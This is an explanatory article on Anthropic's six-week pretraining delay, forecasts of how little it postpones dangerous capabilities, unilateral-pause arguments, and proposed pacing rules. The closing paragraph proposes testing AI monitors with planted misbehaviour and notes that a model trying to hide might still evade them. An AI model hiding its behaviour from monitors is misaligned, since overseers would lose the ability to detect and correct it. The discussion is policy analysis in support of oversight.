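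Anthropic has also delayed work at later stages. It paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models, and this pushed back some launches. It also limited staff use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei on both measures in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, but confuses the release pause with the pretraining delay in the article's opening. The six weeks apply only to pretraining. The release pause has no published length and is supposed to end when the classifiers are good enough.

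The last measure, which Lotz (2026) describes as experimental in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, is a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, Anthropic will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable. Fourteen days is much longer than the 24 hours Anthropic spent reviewing Claude Mythos Preview, and long enough to watch the model do tasks that take several days.

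Staff can still use the model for other work during the wait, and the boundary will be hard to enforce. For example, an engineer who uses the model to speed up a data system may be helping both a current product and the next training run. Anthropic will also have to decide when the two weeks begin for a model that it keeps training.

These measures go further than what Anthropic did in September. In his first essay on pacing, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The step Anthropic took on its own at that time was to offer to embed outside evaluators, who can help a company decide whether to delay a run but don't delay it by their presence alone.

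### Six weeks or three days?

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also says their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, 23% of a six-month lead and 12% of a twelve-month lead.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, arrived at a much smaller number. Using the group's model of AI progress, Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

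The main reason is that staff can keep looking for better training methods with the help of the models they already have, and the delayed run will benefit from whatever they find. Anthropic loses only the additional help the new model would have given during those six weeks.

A much simpler calculation than the group's shows how this can produce such a small number. Suppose that the new model would make research 6% faster than the current one does. Getting it 42 days late then costs

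42 × 0.06 = 2.5 days of research.

If the new model would make research 50% faster, the developer would lose 21 days from the same delay. The loss depends heavily on how much better the next model is at AI research, which a developer cannot know before the run.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right because they are measuring different things. The delay gives Anthropic six more weeks to secure its systems before the next model's weights exist and can be stolen, but it also gives rivals six weeks to catch up. It gives the world only a few more days before the more dangerous models that may come later.

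Anthropic said it delayed the run to make the next model safer, but Lifland's figure does not measure how much safer the extra work will make it. The figure also covers only the postponed run, although moving more than 100 people out of capability teams should slow research further, and other companies might delay their own runs in response. Lifland thinks the model behind the figure underestimates the effect of the delay, but only slightly.

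A wait that applies to every new model has a larger effect. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The table shows Lifland's median estimates, with Gould and Bostock's results in the last column.

| Wait before each new model helps with capabilities research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
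|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The shorter wait delays full automation of AI research by about two weeks. That is at least four times as long as the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities. Each wait slows work on the next model, so the delays accumulate, but only partly, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which Gould and Bostock describe as only slightly behind.

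The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. A company that applied the wait only to its major models would probably be delayed less.

In September Amodei hoped that pacing could provide "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not. Häggström (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate a runaway cycle of self-improvement from extreme capabilities. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days in total, even if research stopped during the waits.

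### Losing ground

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the delay used a hypothetical example to argue against stopping alone. In the example, Anthropic thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic keeps up with its rivals, and a 60% chance if it stops competing. Stopping then looks like the worse choice, even for a company that is very worried about the risks.

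Irving (2026) replies to arguments of this kind in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. A company could stop its frontier training, move staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else follows. It would lose some of its lead but not its place in the field.

To see how much this matters, suppose that the chance of a good outcome rises to 90% if the others follow, and that a company that pauses and then resumes still has a 75% chance. Let q be the probability that the others follow. A permanent stop is better than carrying on if

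0.9q + 0.6(1 − q) > 0.8,

which requires q to be above two-thirds. For a pause that the company can end, 0.75 replaces 0.6, and q only has to be above one-third. The numbers are invented, but being able to resume can clearly make a pause worthwhile when persuading rivals is a long shot.

It is hard to tell whether rivals have paused too. A rival might announce a pause but continue most of its research, or slow down for reasons of its own. Irving argues that companies tend not to act on such ambiguous evidence, and therefore doubts that getting them to promise a pause that depends on their rivals is necessarily easier than getting them to pause outright.

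Anthropic probably lost less ground from its delay than six weeks in a close race would suggest, because OpenAI had also lost time. OpenAI's two-week pause of RL training and its September halt add up to about 25 days, though they stopped different kinds of work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also shifted resources towards safety.

The argument about China mostly concerns much longer delays. Amodei considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that the US is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed.

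In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises much of Amodei's reasoning but agrees with him that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Even on Amodei's figures, a six-week delay would use up less than a quarter of a six-month lead. Fear of China is therefore a poor argument against delays as short as Anthropic's, but a serious one against stopping for years without an agreement.

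Some people suspect that the delay is partly for show and only fills a natural gap between training runs. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover to race ahead, someone inside would probably reveal it. That is plausible, but employees would find an ordinary gap in the schedule less shocking than a secret training run, and might see nothing to report.

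Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise is only weak evidence that investors did not expect the delay to do much commercial damage, because rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend.

### Rules for every company

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wants companies to slow down in predictable and verifiable ways instead of making ad hoc decisions. Anthropic's delay was ad hoc. Executives decided that the company's standard was too low, chose the length of the delay, and will decide in January whether they are satisfied. Other companies cannot easily match a standard that Anthropic has not spelled out.

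Some industry leaders supported shared rules. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's September call for pacing on the day he published it. A workable rule needs a measurable trigger and a test for when work may resume. None of the main proposals fully provides both.

Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a model with "significantly greater capabilities" can help to improve later ones. The length is clear, but someone would have to define the quoted phrase. A qualified agency could extend the wait, but otherwise it would end on schedule even if tests had found a problem.

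Amodei discusses two options for pacing AI development more broadly. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research and development, or it could block models that pass capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He prefers the second option because it gives companies a reason to develop better safety methods. He suggests that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause is warranted.

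In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects to a similar plan, under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover compares this plan to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Nobody knows how to make a convincing argument that a dangerously capable model is safe, so the auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to approve.

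Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face break-in support Westover's concern about slowing down too late, since in both cases the danger appeared before the developer's threshold was reached. However, a limit on research computing would slow careful and careless companies equally, so it would not give either a reason to improve its safeguards.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone". Pretraining loss is the easiest trigger to measure in any of these proposals, though companies would have to agree on a shared test text and a limit. But pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, and Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models, with more post-training,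 could become better AI researchers than any human.

Pachocki's proposal is weakest on when to resume, because it specifies neither the milestone nor who would judge whether a company had reached it. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limits if a reasonable third party enforced them, preferably with restrictions on new pretraining methods to prevent an overhang.

annawang's proposal is easier to verify. A developer would send an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The fingerprint would let the auditor confirm when the clock started and which checkpoint it applied to.

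The restriction would cover all internal use except safety testing, so nobody would have to decide which work counts as capabilities research. Training could continue in the meantime. annawang chose not to block training because doing so would give developers a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing and would cause unused methods to accumulate.

| Proposal | Measurable trigger | Test for resuming | Who decides |
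|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Partly: a significantly more capable model | 60 to 90 days | An agency could extend the wait |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Not specified | "Corresponding improvements" in safety and security | A federal body |
| Pachocki's limits | Yes, for pretraining loss | A milestone not yet specified | Nobody named |
| annawang's filing rule | Partly: a substantially more capable model | A fixed number of days after filing | An auditor verifies the filing |

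A company could satisfy the two rules that have a clear end date by waiting, without making its model any safer. The other two would require evidence of safety, but nobody has specified how much evidence is enough.

Regulators could combine the approaches by requiring both a minimum wait and a test result. For example, independent testers might plant 1,000 instances of misbehaviour in a model's activity records, and the company could resume only if its monitors caught at least 990. Passing would not show that the monitors could catch a model that was trying to hide, so the testers would have to keep making the test harder. But every company would know before starting a run what it had to achieve, and could begin building the monitors early.
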